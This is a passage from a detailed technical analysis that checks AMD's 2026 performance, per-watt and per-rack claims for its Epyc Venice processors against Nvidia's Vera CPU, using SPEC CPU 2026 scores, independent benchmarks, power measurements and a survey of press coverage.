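Two more workloads from the June model support the projection. In the launch tests, Venice was 1.62 times as fast as Turin on both Redis and MySQL order processing, compared with the 1.66 AMD had assumed for each. With these two gains and the better NGINX result, Venice's average lead over Vera in the model falls from 3.30 to 3.23. With the weaker NGINX result, it falls to 3.09.

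This check has several limits. The July servers had one processor and the June nodes had two, although separate copies of a web server should scale well across two processors. AMD's Turin data for June came from tests in October 2024, with older software and perhaps different settings. The power figures for the nodes are still AMD's estimates. The most important limit is that the check replaces only the estimate of Venice's speed. The formula still uses the original estimate of Vera's speed, which could be off by much more.

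### Agents per watt, per dollar and per rack

In its launch press release, AMD (2026) claimed that Venice enables "the most agents per watt, per dollar and per rack". One of these claims contains another 1.7, which is unrelated to TPCx-AI. On a launch slide, AMD shows Venice with 1.7 times as many agents per watt as Turin. It did not run any agents to get this number. It assumed one agent per thread and divided the threads by the rated power:

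(512 ÷ 400) ÷ (384 ÷ 500) = 1.67

The 400 W belong to the low-power Epyc 9956, while AMD's speed results are for the 600 W Epyc 9996. With that chip, the advantage over Turin almost disappears:

(512 ÷ 600) ÷ (384 ÷ 500) = 1.11

A buyer cannot combine the two figures of 1.7 because they describe different chips. The 400 W version has 1.67 times as many threads per watt, but the 1.73 result on TPCx-AI came from another version. AMD gave no TPCx-AI score for the 400 W version, which presumably runs its cores more slowly when they are all busy.

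AMD based its "most agents per dollar" claim on threads divided by list price. The Venice Epyc 9996 has 34.4 threads per $1,000, 7% more than Turin's 32.0, and the Xeon 6980P has 18.3. AMD left Vera out because Nvidia had not published a price, so the claim holds only against AMD's own chips and Intel's. The calculation also excludes the cost of memory and the rest of the server.

For its per-rack claim, AMD returned to the June model and its 100 kW limit but used core counts instead of estimated performance.

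| Claim | Venice model | Venice ÷ Turin | Venice ÷ Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads per rated watt | Epyc 9956, 400 W | 1.67 | 3.27 |
| Threads per rated watt, recalculated | Epyc 9996, 600 W | 1.11 | 2.18 |
| Threads per dollar | Epyc 9996 | 1.07 | No price for Vera |
| Cores per 100 kW rack | Epyc 9996 | 1.12 | 2.08 |

With the 600 W chip, all three advantages over Turin are between 7% and 12%. The advantage over Vera is much larger because Vera has far fewer threads.

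AMD's slide appears to treat Vera more kindly than the endnote beneath it. The endnote lists Vera at 450 W, which would give it about half of Turin's agents per watt. The slide seems to put Vera at 0.9, which matches a setting of 250 W:

(176 ÷ 250) ÷ (384 ÷ 500) = 0.92

At that setting, the 400 W Venice would have 1.8 times as many threads per watt as Vera, and the 600 W Venice 1.2 times as many. AMD claims a lead of up to 2.1 times over Intel, but its inputs for the 288-thread Xeon 6990E+ give exactly 2.0. Dividing the rounded numbers on the slide, 1.7 by 0.8, would give 2.1.

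#### More than 40,000 agents in a rack

In an infographic on the Epyc 9006 series, AMD also advertises "over 40,000 agents" in a single rack. The number comes from a table of rack designs, in which a Supermicro rack with 168 of the 400 W chips has 43,008 cores. AMD counts one agent per core here, but one per thread in its per-watt claim. At one agent per thread, Nvidia's rack of 256 Vera processors would also hold more than 40,000 agents, since it has 45,056 threads.

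The rack table's power estimates also differ from those in the June model. AMD now puts the Vera rack at 185 kW and a Turin rack with 192 processors at 144 kW. Including each processor's share of the server, that is 723 W per Vera and 750 W per Turin, or 4% more for Turin. In June, AMD assumed that a Turin node needs 18% more power than a Vera node. The racks use different server designs, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable, but the newer one is more favourable to AMD.

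#### Threads as a measure of agents

AMD states in its footnotes that agent counts are estimates based on threads, and that real capacity depends on the workload, memory and software. In AMD's own tool-call test, the amount of work completed was not proportional to thread count. Graviton5, with 192 threads, completed 41% more work than the Xeon, which has 256. Turin has twice as many threads as Graviton5 but completed only 19% more work.

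This is because each Graviton5 thread has a core to itself, while two threads share each core in the Xeon and Turin. Vera also runs two threads per core, but its cores are larger than those of the dense Venice chip, and each has more memory bandwidth. Counting threads treats Vera and Venice threads as equal, which probably exaggerates Venice's lead for agents that keep their threads busy.

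## The July comparison of Venice and Vera on SPEC CPU 2026

Days before the Venice launch, Nvidia published the first standard test results for Vera, from the SPEC CPU 2026 suite. AMD ran the same suite on Venice and claimed 2.2 times Vera's throughput. This was the first time the two companies' own runs of the same test could be compared. In June, AMD had estimated that a Venice server was about 3.4 times ahead on the older SPEC CPU 2017.

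### What the suite contains

SPEC released the CPU 2026 suite on 5 May (SPEC, 2026). It has 52 benchmarks, up from 43 in the 2017 version, and more than twice as much source code. A committee that includes AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia picked the 38 underlying applications from more than 70 candidates. SPEC also dropped some programs, including the x264 video encoder, according to heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years*.

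Both companies used the integer rate group, which has 14 programs. Among them are two compilers, a Python interpreter, a database, a chess engine and a tool that checks C++ code for errors. Several of these resemble what an agent runs in a sandbox more closely than AMD's June workloads do. Each program's score follows this formula:

score = number of copies × reference time ÷ run time

The overall score is the geometric mean of the 14 results and is on a different scale from the 2017 scores. Two 192-core Epyc 9965 processors (Turin) hold a record of 3,240 on the old suite, but their best score on the new one in SPEC's list of official results was only 1,270 as of May. Ratios between similar chips change less from one suite to the other. The Epyc 9965 server scores 1.66 times as much as its predecessor, the Epyc 9754, on the old suite and 1.70 times as much on the new one.

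For an official result, a company submits its run to SPEC, which publishes it with the time for each program and details of the hardware and compiler. Nvidia tested Vera in a pre-production server and could not submit the result, so it had to call its scores "estimated". The label can mislead, because Nvidia ran all 14 integer rate programs on Vera rather than projecting the scores from other results. AMD also calls its SPEC CPU 2017 score for Venice "estimated", but that score may be partly a projection.

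### Nvidia's scores for Vera

Nvidia published its results on 21 July, according to Quartz (2026). A server with two Veras scored 925, and one with two 128-core Epyc 9755 processors, also Turin models, scored 898. Nvidia compiled the programs for both servers with GNU 15.2, a free compiler.

In the GCC compiler test, each copy took 296 seconds on the Vera server, Tom's Hardware reported, and 634 seconds on a server with two Epyc 9965 processors, according to an official SPEC result. Both servers ran one copy per thread, which meant 768 copies at once on the Epyc server and 352 on the Vera server. Their scores were therefore close, at 831 for the Epyc and 817 for Vera. An agent waiting for one compilation would get its result sooner on Vera, but a long queue of compilations would take about as long on either server.

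Vera's 3% lead over the Epyc 9755 depends on the compiler. SPEC lists an official score of 985 for two of the same Epyc processors, 10% above Nvidia's 898, and a Dell server with them reached 1,070, which is 19% above it. AMD's compiler probably accounts for much of the difference. ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* noted that the official Epyc scores above 1,000 used that compiler. Nvidia's choice of the GNU 15.2 compiler is still reasonable, since many buyers run software that someone else compiled with a free compiler.

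Nvidia emphasized performance per core, where its scores put Vera 50% ahead of the Epyc 9755. Choosing the 9755 as the rival helped Nvidia because, according to ServeTheHome, that chip runs under load at clock speeds 10 to 28% below those of Turin models with fewer cores.

### AMD's reply

AMD made two claims at its launch on 23 July, both for integer throughput:

- The 256-core Venice does 2.2 times the work of Vera.
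- A 96-core, high-frequency Venice does 1.2 times the work of Vera per core.

AMD tested Venice with GNU 15.2 and used Nvidia's published results for Vera, Tom's Hardware reported.

The 2.2 ratio compares servers with two processors each, so the ratio per processor is also 2.2. In a later post, NVIDIA gives Venice's score as 2,070, which divided by 925 is 2.24. The 2,070 cannot plausibly be for a single processor, because one Venice would then be more than three times as fast as one Turin.

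AMD does not appear to have submitted these scores to SPEC. Its July sales document links to SPEC's records for Turin and the Xeon but gives only AMD's own 2017-suite estimate for Venice. The 2.2 ratio is one company's unofficial score divided by the other's, although both companies had reason to make their own chips look fast.

#### How far the comparison is "apples-to-apples"

AMD's Ravi Kuppuswamy told reporters that "everything is apples-to-apples comparison, same compiler". The Epyc 9755 scores show that using the same compiler matters. Venice's lead would probably have been larger if AMD had used its own. But the shared compiler, GNU 15.2, produces x86 code for Venice and Arm code for Vera, and it may not optimize equally well for both.

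Venice has 2.91 times as many cores as Vera and is rated at 600 W, compared with a maximum of 450 W for Vera. Venice uses DDR5 memory, while Vera uses LPDDR5X. AMD specified fast MRDIMM modules for its SPEC CPU 2017 estimate and may have used them here too. These differences don't make the test unfair to someone choosing between the two finished products, but they limit what readers can conclude about the cores from the 2.2 figure.

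Dividing by the number of cores reverses the result:

2.2 ÷ 2.91 = 0.76

A dense Venice core has about three quarters of the throughput of a Vera core when both chips are fully loaded. AMD's June table had implied that the Venice core would be 16% faster on SPECrate.

The second claim implies a score of about 1,210 for two 96-core Venice processors (1.2 × 925 × 192 ÷ 176). The table compares this score with the others.

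| Server | Compiler | Cores | Score | Score per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 96-core Venice (implied) | GNU 15.2 | 192 | 1,210 | 6.3 |
| One Epyc 9375F (Turin) | Vendor's | 32 | 200 | 6.3 |
| Two Vera | GNU 15.2 | 176 | 925 | 5.3 |
| Two Epyc 9575F (Turin) | Vendor's | 128 | 630 | 4.9 |
| Two Epyc 9755 (Turin) | Vendor's | 256 | 1,070 | 4.2 |
| Two Epyc 9996 (Venice) | GNU 15.2 | 512 | 2,070 | 4.0 |
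| Two Epyc 9755, Nvidia's test | GNU 15.2 | 256 | 898 | 3.5 |
| Two Epyc 9965 (Turin) | Vendor's | 384 | 1,270 | 3.3 |

Per-core scores depend heavily on how many cores share the processor's power and memory. Turin models range from 3.3 to 6.3 points per core, and the 32-core version already beats Vera on this measure, with the help of AMD's compiler. Nvidia's 50% lead per core and AMD's 20% lead per core therefore both depend partly on which model each company picked.

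#### Performance per watt

At the rated powers AMD uses, the 256-core Venice has a clear lead per watt:

2.2 ÷ (600 ÷ 450) = 1.65

Venice's 600 W excludes the memory modules. Neither AMD nor Nvidia makes clear whether Vera's 450 W includes memory. In the June power example, memory accounted for 133 W per Venice and 30 W per Vera. With memory counted at those figures, Venice would have 1.44 times Vera's performance per watt if the 450 W excludes memory and 1.35 times if it includes it. Venice's lead would be smaller still if Nvidia ran Vera below 450 W.

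The 96-core chip does worse on this measure. It does 1.2 times as much work per core as Vera, or 1.31 times as much per processor. Tom's Hardware wrote that AMD ran both Venice designs at 600 W, which is 1.33 times Vera's power and would leave the 96-core chip about level with Vera per watt (1.31 ÷ 1.33 = 0.98). But the site's table of models rates the high-frequency Epyc 9686F at 500 W, and at that power the chip would do 1.18 times as much work per watt as Vera. AMD may have raised the chip's power limit for the test, or the 600 W may apply only to the larger model.

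### The July score in the June formula

In AMD's June rack model, 100 kW powers 0.71 Venice nodes for each Vera node. With the July score, the lead of a Venice rack becomes:

2.2 × 0.71 = 1.56

Based on the unrounded scores, a Venice rack would do 1.59 times as much work as a Vera rack. That is a much smaller advantage than AMD projected in June, when its ratios were 2.40 for SPECrate 2017 and 3.30 for the average of its six workloads.

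A Venice node's lead over a Vera node equals the Turin-to-Vera ratio multiplied by the Venice-to-Turin ratio. Comparing each ratio across the two suites shows how much each contributed to the change in the lead.

| Ratio of two-processor servers | AMD's figures for SPEC CPU 2017 | Scores on SPEC CPU 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turin (Epyc 9965) ÷ Vera | 1.88 | 1.37 |
| Venice (Epyc 9996) ÷ Turin | 1.79 | 1.63 |
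| Venice ÷ Vera | 3.36 | 2.24 |

Most of the fall is in the ratio of Turin to Vera. That ratio has probably fallen further than the scores show, because Turin's 1,270 was obtained with a vendor's compiler, while Vera and Venice were tested with GNU 15.2. With the same compiler, Turin would likely score lower, which would bring it closer to Vera and increase Venice's gain over it. AMD's estimate of its own chip therefore looks sound, but it seems to have underestimated Vera.

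The new programs are a second possible explanation. NVIDIA designed Vera's cores for software with large amounts of code and frequent branches, such as compilers and interpreters, and the 2026 suite includes more such software. Vera might have scored closer to AMD's estimate on the 2017 suite. Running the 2017 suite on Vera with GNU 15.2 would distinguish between the two explanations.

SPECrate is also only one of the six workloads in the June model. Replacing 2.40 with 1.56 for SPECrate alone lowers the average lead from 3.30 to 3.07. If AMD overestimated the lead by the same proportion on all six workloads, the average would be about 2.1. The SPEC scores cannot be used to determine which average is closer to the actual lead, because the suite contains no web server and no test of Redis or Memcached. SPEC does not claim that a standard benchmark can replace a test of the buyer's own application.

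### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia responded to the Venice scores by claiming that Vera delivers up to 1.5 times Venice's performance per core on four workloads typical of agents. Nvidia describes these as compiler, static analysis and Python benchmarks. It compared Vera with the dense 256-core Venice, not the 96-core model that AMD says is faster per core than Vera.

Nvidia had only Venice's overall score of 2,070. To estimate a score for each program, it assumed that Venice's relative performance across the programs matched what it had measured on Turin. The table applies the same method to official SPEC results from one run on two Epyc 9965 (Turin) processors, which scored 1,210 overall. It multiplies each Turin result by 2,070 ÷ 1,210, then divides by the number of cores.

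| Program | Two Vera | Two Epyc 9965 | Vera core ÷ Venice core (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC compiler | 817 | 831 | 1.67 |
| Logic design for chips (abc) | 823 | 878 | 1.59 |
| C++ code checker (cppcheck) | 890 | 971 | 1.56 |
| Chip layout (vpr) | 815 | 926 | 1.50 |
| Processor simulator (gem5) | 1,300 | 1,510 | 1.46 |
| Python interpreter | 1,240 | 1,490 | 1.42 |
| Network simulator (ns-3) | 1,670 | 2,040 | 1.39 |
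| SQLite database | 744 | 949 | 1.33 |
| Network simulator (OMNeT++) | 842 | 1,110 | 1.29 |
| LLVM compiler | 909 | 1,200 | 1.29 |
| Compression (zstd) | 483 | 684 | 1.20 |
| Encryption (SEAL) | 816 | 1,220 | 1.14 |
| Othello program (ntest) | 830 | 1,430 | 0.99 |
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 1,370 | 3,010 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 925 | 1,210 | 1.30 |

A Vera core averages 1.48 times the performance of a Venice core on the two compilers, the code checker and Python, so Nvidia's figure of 1.5 is about what its method should produce. The average across all 14 programs is 1.30, and the Venice core is faster on the chess engine.

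The method probably exaggerates Vera's lead on GCC. The 192-core Turin has 50% more cores than the 128-core Turin but scores only 15% higher on GCC, which suggests that it runs short of cache or memory bandwidth. Venice has twice as much cache per core as the 192-core Turin, so it may well gain more on GCC than on the average program.

Nvidia also argued in its reply against AMD's strategy of selling different processors for different jobs. The company analysed 163,594 agent sessions and found that more than 97% had a unique pattern of steps. In its view, an operator can't plan a mix of specialized chips around such varied work and should buy one balanced design. That figure alone doesn't support the conclusion, because a data centre runs thousands of sessions at once, and their combined demand can be steady even if no two are alike. Nvidia's example of a 33-minute coding session is better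 evidence for fast cores, since the main agent spent most of that time on steps that each depended on the one before.

### Official results for Venice

By mid-November, server makers had submitted Venice results for another part of the suite, integer speed. This test runs one copy of each program at a time and lets it use many threads, so it measures how quickly a single job finishes. SPEC's list includes Venice servers from Dell, HPE and Supermicro but no Vera servers.

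A Dell server with one Epyc 9996 scored 10.6, and the best server with two scored 10.8. The second processor added almost nothing because a single job rarely keeps 512 cores busy. The best server with two Epyc 9965 processors scored 8.46, so Venice led Turin by 28%. Two of the high-frequency 96-core Epyc 9686F chips scored 9.35, less than one 256-core chip. These scores don't affect the 2.2 figure, which measures total throughput.

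Some entries also include an energy score, where higher is better. In one run, a Dell server with a single Epyc 9996 scored 6.63 for speed and 2.53 for energy. A Lenovo server with a 96-core Turin, the Epyc 9655, scored 6.35 and 3.17. The older chip used less energy at nearly the same speed, though this test leaves much of a 256-core processor idle.

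## What outside testers measured

Outside testers worked with Vera first. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*, reported that by 28 October 2026 Oracle was offering servers with standalone Veras, which have no GPUs attached. Two days later, Tom's Hardware published its results in *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center*, which compares the chip with Turin and with Granite Rapids-AP, the Intel family that includes the Xeon 6980P. Vera came first in Python, the language of much agent software, and had the highest memory bandwidth. According to Roach, its bandwidth far exceeded even that of a server with two Xeons.

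Phoronix had already tested a server with two Veras, and ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) describes that test in detail. In November, Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith (2026) of the University of Bristol published *NVIDIA Vera*, the most thorough study of the chip so far. Tom's Hardware followed with Venice on 10 November.

| Tester | Chips tested | Compared with | Programs |
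|---|---|---|---|
| Phoronix, early October | Two Veras | Pairs of Epyc 9575F, Epyc 9755 and Xeon 6980P | Scientific computing |
| Tom's Hardware, 30 October | Vera | Turin, Granite Rapids-AP | SPEC CPU, Python, databases, compiling, video and others |
| Moore and colleagues, November | One Vera | One Grace, a 96-core Turin, a 96-core Xeon | Scientific computing, memory tests |
| Tom's Hardware, 10 November | Two Epyc 9996 (Venice); Epyc 9686F (Venice) | Turin, Vera | SPEC CPU, Python, databases, compiling, rendering and others |

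These tests are mostly scientific computing, while AMD's June claim was about web servers, databases and caches. The results are therefore better evidence about the chips themselves than about their performance on AMD's six workloads.

### Two Veras in one server

In Phoronix's October test, unlike its May test, every server had two processors. Each had 1,536 GB of memory. The Vera server used LPDDR5X at 9,600 million transfers a second, the Epyc servers used DDR5 at 6,400 million, and the Xeon server used MRDIMMs at 8,800 million. The equal memory capacity makes this comparison better controlled than AMD's 2024 MySQL test.

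The programs included OpenFOAM, which simulates the flow of air and liquids, and the weather model WRF. Vera had the highest geometric mean, although it had 176 cores and the Epyc 9755 and Xeon servers had 256. It did best on programs that need a lot of memory bandwidth. TweakPC's *NVIDIA* adds that Vera beat the Epycs on only some of the OpenFOAM data sets, and that AMD's chips still led in some other tests.

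Vera's cores usually peaked at 3.2 to 3.3 GHz, according to ServerNews, compared with 3.9 GHz for the Xeon, 4.3 GHz for the Epyc 9755 and 5.0 GHz for the Epyc 9575F.

#### Measured power

Phoronix also recorded power draw, which Nvidia had not permitted in May. The two Veras averaged 842 W, or 421 W per processor, which is 94% of the 450 W rating that AMD used in its June model. They peaked at 1,044 W, or 522 W per processor, 16% above the rating. Short bursts could explain the excess, as could memory power if Vera's sensor includes it.

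Two Epyc 9755 processors drew about as much power as the two Veras, and two Epyc 9575Fs drew slightly more. The Xeons drew nearly 1,000 W. TweakPC reports that Vera led in performance per watt in several measurements.

These readings differ from AMD's assumptions in two ways. AMD assigned Xeon and Turin servers the same power, but Phoronix's Xeons drew almost a fifth more than the Epyc 9755s. AMD also assumed that a Turin server draws 18% more power than a Vera server. If the processors draw the same amount, any difference must come from the memory and other parts. Using the earlier example's figures of 100 W of memory per Turin, 30 W per Vera and 300 W for the rest of each server, a Turin server draws 12% more. However, AMD's model used the 192-core Epyc 9965 as its Turin processor, which has the same 500 W rating as the 9755 but may behave differently under load.

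### Vera's gain over Grace

AMD estimated Vera's speed by multiplying Grace's results by 1.63. Moore and colleagues measured the speed of one Vera relative to one Grace on other programs.

Nvidia supplied an engineering sample of Vera with a power limit equivalent to 450 W and hosted the researchers at its headquarters. They used one of the two Grace chips in each node of the Isambard 3 supercomputer and rented the Turin and Xeon servers from Amazon. They compiled everything with GCC 15.3 and used the same open-source mathematical libraries on all four chips.

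The last column reduces AMD's projected lead in proportion to each measured gain, as if the gain held for all six of AMD's workloads.

| Programs | Vera ÷ Grace | Lead of a Venice rack in AMD's model |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's June assumption | 1.63 | 3.30 |
| Six scientific applications | 1.89 | 2.85 |
| Nine NAS kernels (small numerical programs) | 2.13 | 2.53 |
| Four miniapps (reduced versions of larger programs) | 2.41 | 2.23 |

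All three averages are higher than AMD's factor, mainly because of memory bandwidth. On the STREAM test, Vera sustained 1,088 GB/s, 2.42 times Grace's 449 GB/s. Programs that move a lot of data gained about as much. OpenFOAM ran 2.20 times as fast as on Grace, and the fluid simulation CloverLeaf ran 2.76 times as fast. Programs that depend more on calculation gained less. CP2K, which simulates atoms, ran 1.68 times as fast, and CASTEP, which calculates the properties of materials, ran 1.43 times as fast.

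AMD's NGINX test uses little memory bandwidth, so the averages above probably overstate Vera's gain on it. The study's findings about threads and latency are more relevant to AMD's server workloads, and only some of them favor Vera.

Vera can run two threads per core and Grace only one. When both threads are active, an Olympus core divides nearly all its internal resources in half, so that each thread has its own execution units and the two mainly share the caches. Intel's version lets both threads draw on the same execution units as needed. (Nvidia's white paper draws conventional multithreading as threads taking turns, a picture that Cozma and Lam (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*, criticized, although they called the Olympus core itself "genuinely formidable".)

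The second thread helped most on Neutral, a neutron simulation that reads from scattered places in memory and spends much of its time waiting. Vera ran it 1.91 times as fast with two threads per core as with one. The average benefit on the scientific applications was only 11%. Redis and Memcached also look up scattered items in memory, so Vera might gain more than 63% over Grace on them. But Vera had the slowest access to main memory of the four chips once the data exceeded 512 MB, which would slow each request to a large in-memory store.

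AMD's multiplier looks low for programs limited by memory bandwidth, and plausible or even high for some limited by computation. Running NGINX, Redis and MySQL on both of Nvidia's chips would show whether the multiplier is right for AMD's model.

### The 256-core Venice against Turin

Tom's Hardware tested a server with two Epyc 9996 processors (1,024 threads in total) and found gains of up to 93% over the previous generation. That is more than the 73% in AMD's July TPCx-AI result and the 63% gain in SPECrate 2026 scores.

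What a 93% gain says about the new cores depends on the Turin model behind it:

- Against two 192-core Epyc 9965s, Venice has 1.33 times as many cores, so each one does 1.93 ÷ 1.33 = 1.45 times as much work.
- Against two 128-core Epyc 9755s, Venice has twice as many cores, so each one does 1.93 ÷ 2 = 0.97 times as much.

Both Turin models are rated at 500 W, so in either case the best result is a 61% gain per rated watt (1.93 ÷ 1.2).

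A gain of 45% per core is high but possible. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Leaked 256-core Zen 6c EPYC CPU destroys Zen 5* reported early single-threaded results that hinted at 24% more work per clock cycle. The base clock of the Epyc 9996 is 13% higher than that of the Epyc 9965. Together with the extra cores, this gives:

1.24 × 1.13 × 1.33 = 1.87

A program would gain that much only if it kept every core busy without waiting for memory. The calculation also relies on a leak and on base clocks. Ordinary work falls short of the calculated gain, with an average gain of 1.50 in AMD's own five-part agent benchmark.

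Programs that run one job at a time gain much less, 28% in the server makers' official SPEC results. The gain for web serving is less certain because AMD's two NGINX tests gave different results. For a buyer replacing Turin servers, 93% is therefore better read as the top of a wide range.

### Fast Venice cores against Vera

Tom's Hardware concluded that the 96-core Epyc 9686F "outclasses" Vera. This matches the direction of AMD's July claim that a high-frequency 96-core Venice does 20% more work per core.

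A processor can lead overall without leading per core or per watt. The Epyc 9686F has 9% more cores than Vera (96 ÷ 88) and an 11% higher power rating (500 W ÷ 450 W), so if it did 8% more work, it would still be slightly slower per core and less efficient at the rated powers. If it had the 20% per-core lead that AMD claims, it would be ahead overall, per core and per watt.

Results from the older Epyc 9575F make a Venice win over Vera more plausible. ServeTheHome considers this 64-core Turin chip the closest match to how Nvidia tuned Vera, because AMD designed it for speed per core. In Phoronix's May review, Vera outperformed it by 10% with 38% more cores, so the Turin chip was about 25% faster per core. But some of those tests could not use all of Vera's cores, which makes its cores look slower than they are.

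The Bristol study's results were more mixed. It compared Vera with a 96-core Turin, the Epyc 9R45, which is a cloud model with only one thread available per core. Vera beat it on most programs, but each maker's advantage depended strongly on the type of work.

| Program | Vera ÷ 96-core Turin | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | 3.28 | Memory bandwidth |
| CP2K | 1.63 | Little benefit from Turin's wider vector units |
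| CASTEP | 0.88 | Mathematical libraries |
| miniBUDE | 0.42 | Turin's wider vector units |

Turin's vector units handle 512 bits per instruction and Vera's handle 128, though each Vera core has six vector units. On miniBUDE, a benchmark that models how molecules fit together, a Vera core executed 3.9 times as many instructions as a Turin core. Venice keeps the 512-bit instructions, so a fast Venice chip should retain this advantage on heavy calculation.

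Vera's bandwidth advantage is less certain. The rented Turin server sustained only 332 GB/s, or 54% of the 614 GB/s peak AMD lists for the Epyc 9965, so it may be a weak example of its generation. Venice's peak bandwidth exceeds Vera's peak of 1,229 GB/s with MRDIMMs, but with ordinary DDR5 it is lower than even the bandwidth Moore and colleagues measured on Vera.

### The 256-core Venice against Vera

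The main figure for the largest Venice's total throughput is still AMD's claim that it scores 2.24 times as high as Vera on SPECrate 2026. AMD most recently promoted that figure in a September comparison, covered in TweakTown's *AMD claims its EPYC Venice CPU beats NVIDIA Vera* (2026). The independent results show where that lead should shrink.

In Phoronix's October test, two Veras did more work than two Epyc 9755s. Venice would therefore have to do more than 4.65 times the work of the Epyc 9755 on those programs to match the 4.65-times lead over Vera that AMD's June model assumes for its six workloads. No Venice result comes close to that. AMD never claimed such a lead for scientific software, but a buyer could easily read "3.3 times" as a general comparison of the two chips.

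Where memory bandwidth sets the limit, the ratio of peak bandwidths gives a rough estimate. If Venice sustains the same share of its peak as Vera does, the result is:

- with MRDIMMs: 1,638 ÷ 1,229 = 1.33
- with ordinary DDR5: 1,024 ÷ 1,229 = 0.83

On such programs the 256-core chip would do at most a third more work than Vera, and with cheaper memory it would do less than Vera. Its much larger cache could improve these figures if the data fits. The two companies' SPEC comparison doesn't cover this case, because both used the integer group. SPEC CPU 2026 also includes CloverLeaf and the heat simulation TeaLeaf, which are limited by memory bandwidth on a single server, but they aren't in that group. The two chips' scores would probably be closer on the floating-point part of the suite.

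### The rack calculation with measured power

AMD's rack formula divides the performance ratio of two nodes by their power ratio. Calculating this from measurements requires the throughput and power of both a Venice server and a Vera server, running the same set of programs. The largest gap in the data is the lack of a power measurement for a Venice server. AMD rates Venice's processors at 600 W, and Phoronix took a power reading for Vera's.

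An older ServeTheHome article, *AMD EPYC 9005 Turin Turns Transcendent Performance with 768 Threads Per Server*, reports that a server with two 500 W Turin processors drew 1.5 to 1.7 kW, and that the processors did use 500 W each. This leaves 500 to 700 W for the 24 memory modules, drives, network cards and cooling. The earlier example in this reference allowed 500 W for these parts of a Turin server, which is at the low end of that range.

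With the example's figures for memory (60 W for two Veras and 266 W for two Venices) and 300 W for other parts, the steps are:

1. Vera node, with measured processor power: 842 + 60 + 300 = 1,202 W.
2. Venice node, if the processors draw their full rating: 1,200 + 266 + 300 = 1,766 W.
3. Venice node, if the processors draw 84% of their rating, like the Epyc 9755s in Phoronix's test: 1,010 + 266 + 300 = 1,576 W.
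4. Power ratios: 1,766 ÷ 1,202 = 1.47 and 1,576 ÷ 1,202 = 1.31.

AMD's ratio of 1.41 is between the two. Dividing the performance ratios by them gives a Venice rack's lead over a Vera rack.

| Programs | Venice node ÷ Vera node | Rack lead, Venice at full rating | Rack lead, Venice at 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2026 integer, makers' own scores | 2.24 | 1.52 | 1.71 |
| Limited by bandwidth, Venice with MRDIMMs | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
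| Limited by bandwidth, Venice with DDR5 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Vera's processor power is the only independent measurement in this table, and Phoronix took it during scientific programs, not SPEC runs. If the other parts draw 500 W instead of 300 W, the SPEC leads rise to 1.60 and 1.77. The type of program therefore affects the comparison far more than the remaining uncertainty about power. On bandwidth-limited work, a 100 kW rack of Veras could match or beat a 100 kW rack of the largest Venice model.

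The number of nodes that fit within a power limit also depends on whether the operator plans for average or peak power. At Vera's average power, 100 kW would run 83 of these example nodes. An operator who has to stay below the limit at every moment would plan for the 1,044 W peak and could run 71. Planning for peaks would favour whichever processor's power varies less. Venice also has new power-management functions, so a useful measurement would need to state their settings.

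### Why the results differ

Some disagreements between the tests come from programs that cannot use all the threads. Using the second thread on each Vera core sped up only four of the nine NAS kernels. It cut performance by 39% on FT, which calculates Fourier transforms, because two sets of data competed for each core's cache. After Moore and colleagues changed the size of the program's data blocks, the second threads raised performance by 13%. A server with 1,024 threads gives programs many more chances to run into such limits. AMD's June tests mostly avoided them by running many separate copies of a program.

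The amount of data can even change which processor is faster. On CG, a kernel that solves large systems of equations, Vera beat the 96-core Turin with a smaller data set, but Turin was 1.22 times as fast with a larger one. The larger set made Vera look up far more memory addresses that its cores no longer had stored, more than 90 times as many per operation as Turin.

In some cases, compilers and libraries affect the results as much as the hardware does. With the researchers' settings, GCC used only half the width of the Xeon's vector units on miniBUDE, which made that chip look slow. CASTEP spends most of its time in a mathematical library, and the optimized versions that AMD, Intel and Nvidia offer would probably improve the results for all three makers' chips. Using the same open-source software for every chip keeps any one maker from benefiting from its own tuning, but a buyer who runs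 CASTEP every day would install the faster library. The researchers could not explain a few of the results. On EP, a test of pure calculation, the Turin and Xeon cores were busy only 61% and 53% of the time.

The number of processors and the layout of their cores also affect the results. Moore and colleagues measured about 27 nanoseconds to pass data between two Turin cores on the same chiplet, but 130 to 244 nanoseconds between cores on different chiplets. Vera has all its cores on one piece of silicon, and its slowest pair took 77 nanoseconds. That design suits a single large job whose threads constantly exchange data. Thousands of independent web requests can make much better use of the 512 cores in a two-processor Venice server than such a job can.

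## How the press reported the claims

Some sites presented AMD's June claim as a calculation that needed explaining, and others as a victory over Nvidia. The articles differed less than their headlines. Eight reports from June all mentioned the 100 kW limit and described at least part of the comparison as modelled, projected or estimated, but only three stated outright that AMD had not tested Vera.

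Tom's Hardware, HotHardware and Overclock3D published three of the eight articles. The others are TechSpot's *AMD claims next-gen Zen 6 server CPU will deliver 330% of Nvidia*, DataCenterNews' *AMD touts EPYC rack throughput for agentic AI systems* (2026), TweakTown's *AMD says its next-gen EPYC 'Venice' processor is over 3X faster*, Mujtaba's *AMD Says EPYC Turin Already Crushes NVIDIA Vera by 2.37x* on Wccftech, and a PCMag story excerpted in APH Networks' *AMD: Our Next Server Chips Will Trounce Nvidia's Vera*.

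| Outlet | Words from the headline | Modelled or estimated? | AMD had not tested Vera? | 100 kW limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | "beats Vera by 3.3x in rack-level performance" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overclock3D | "huge CPU advantage" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PCMag, via APH Networks | "Will Trounce Nvidia's Vera" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HotHardware | "Smokes NVIDIA Vera In AI Servers" | Yes | Indirectly | Yes |
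| TweakTown | "over 3X faster than NVIDIA Vera" | For Vera only | Indirectly | Yes |
| TechSpot | "330% of Nvidia Vera's performance per rack" | Yes | No | Yes |
| DataCenterNews | "touts EPYC rack throughput" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wccftech, by Mujtaba | "Already Crushes NVIDIA Vera by 2.37x" | Yes | No | Yes |

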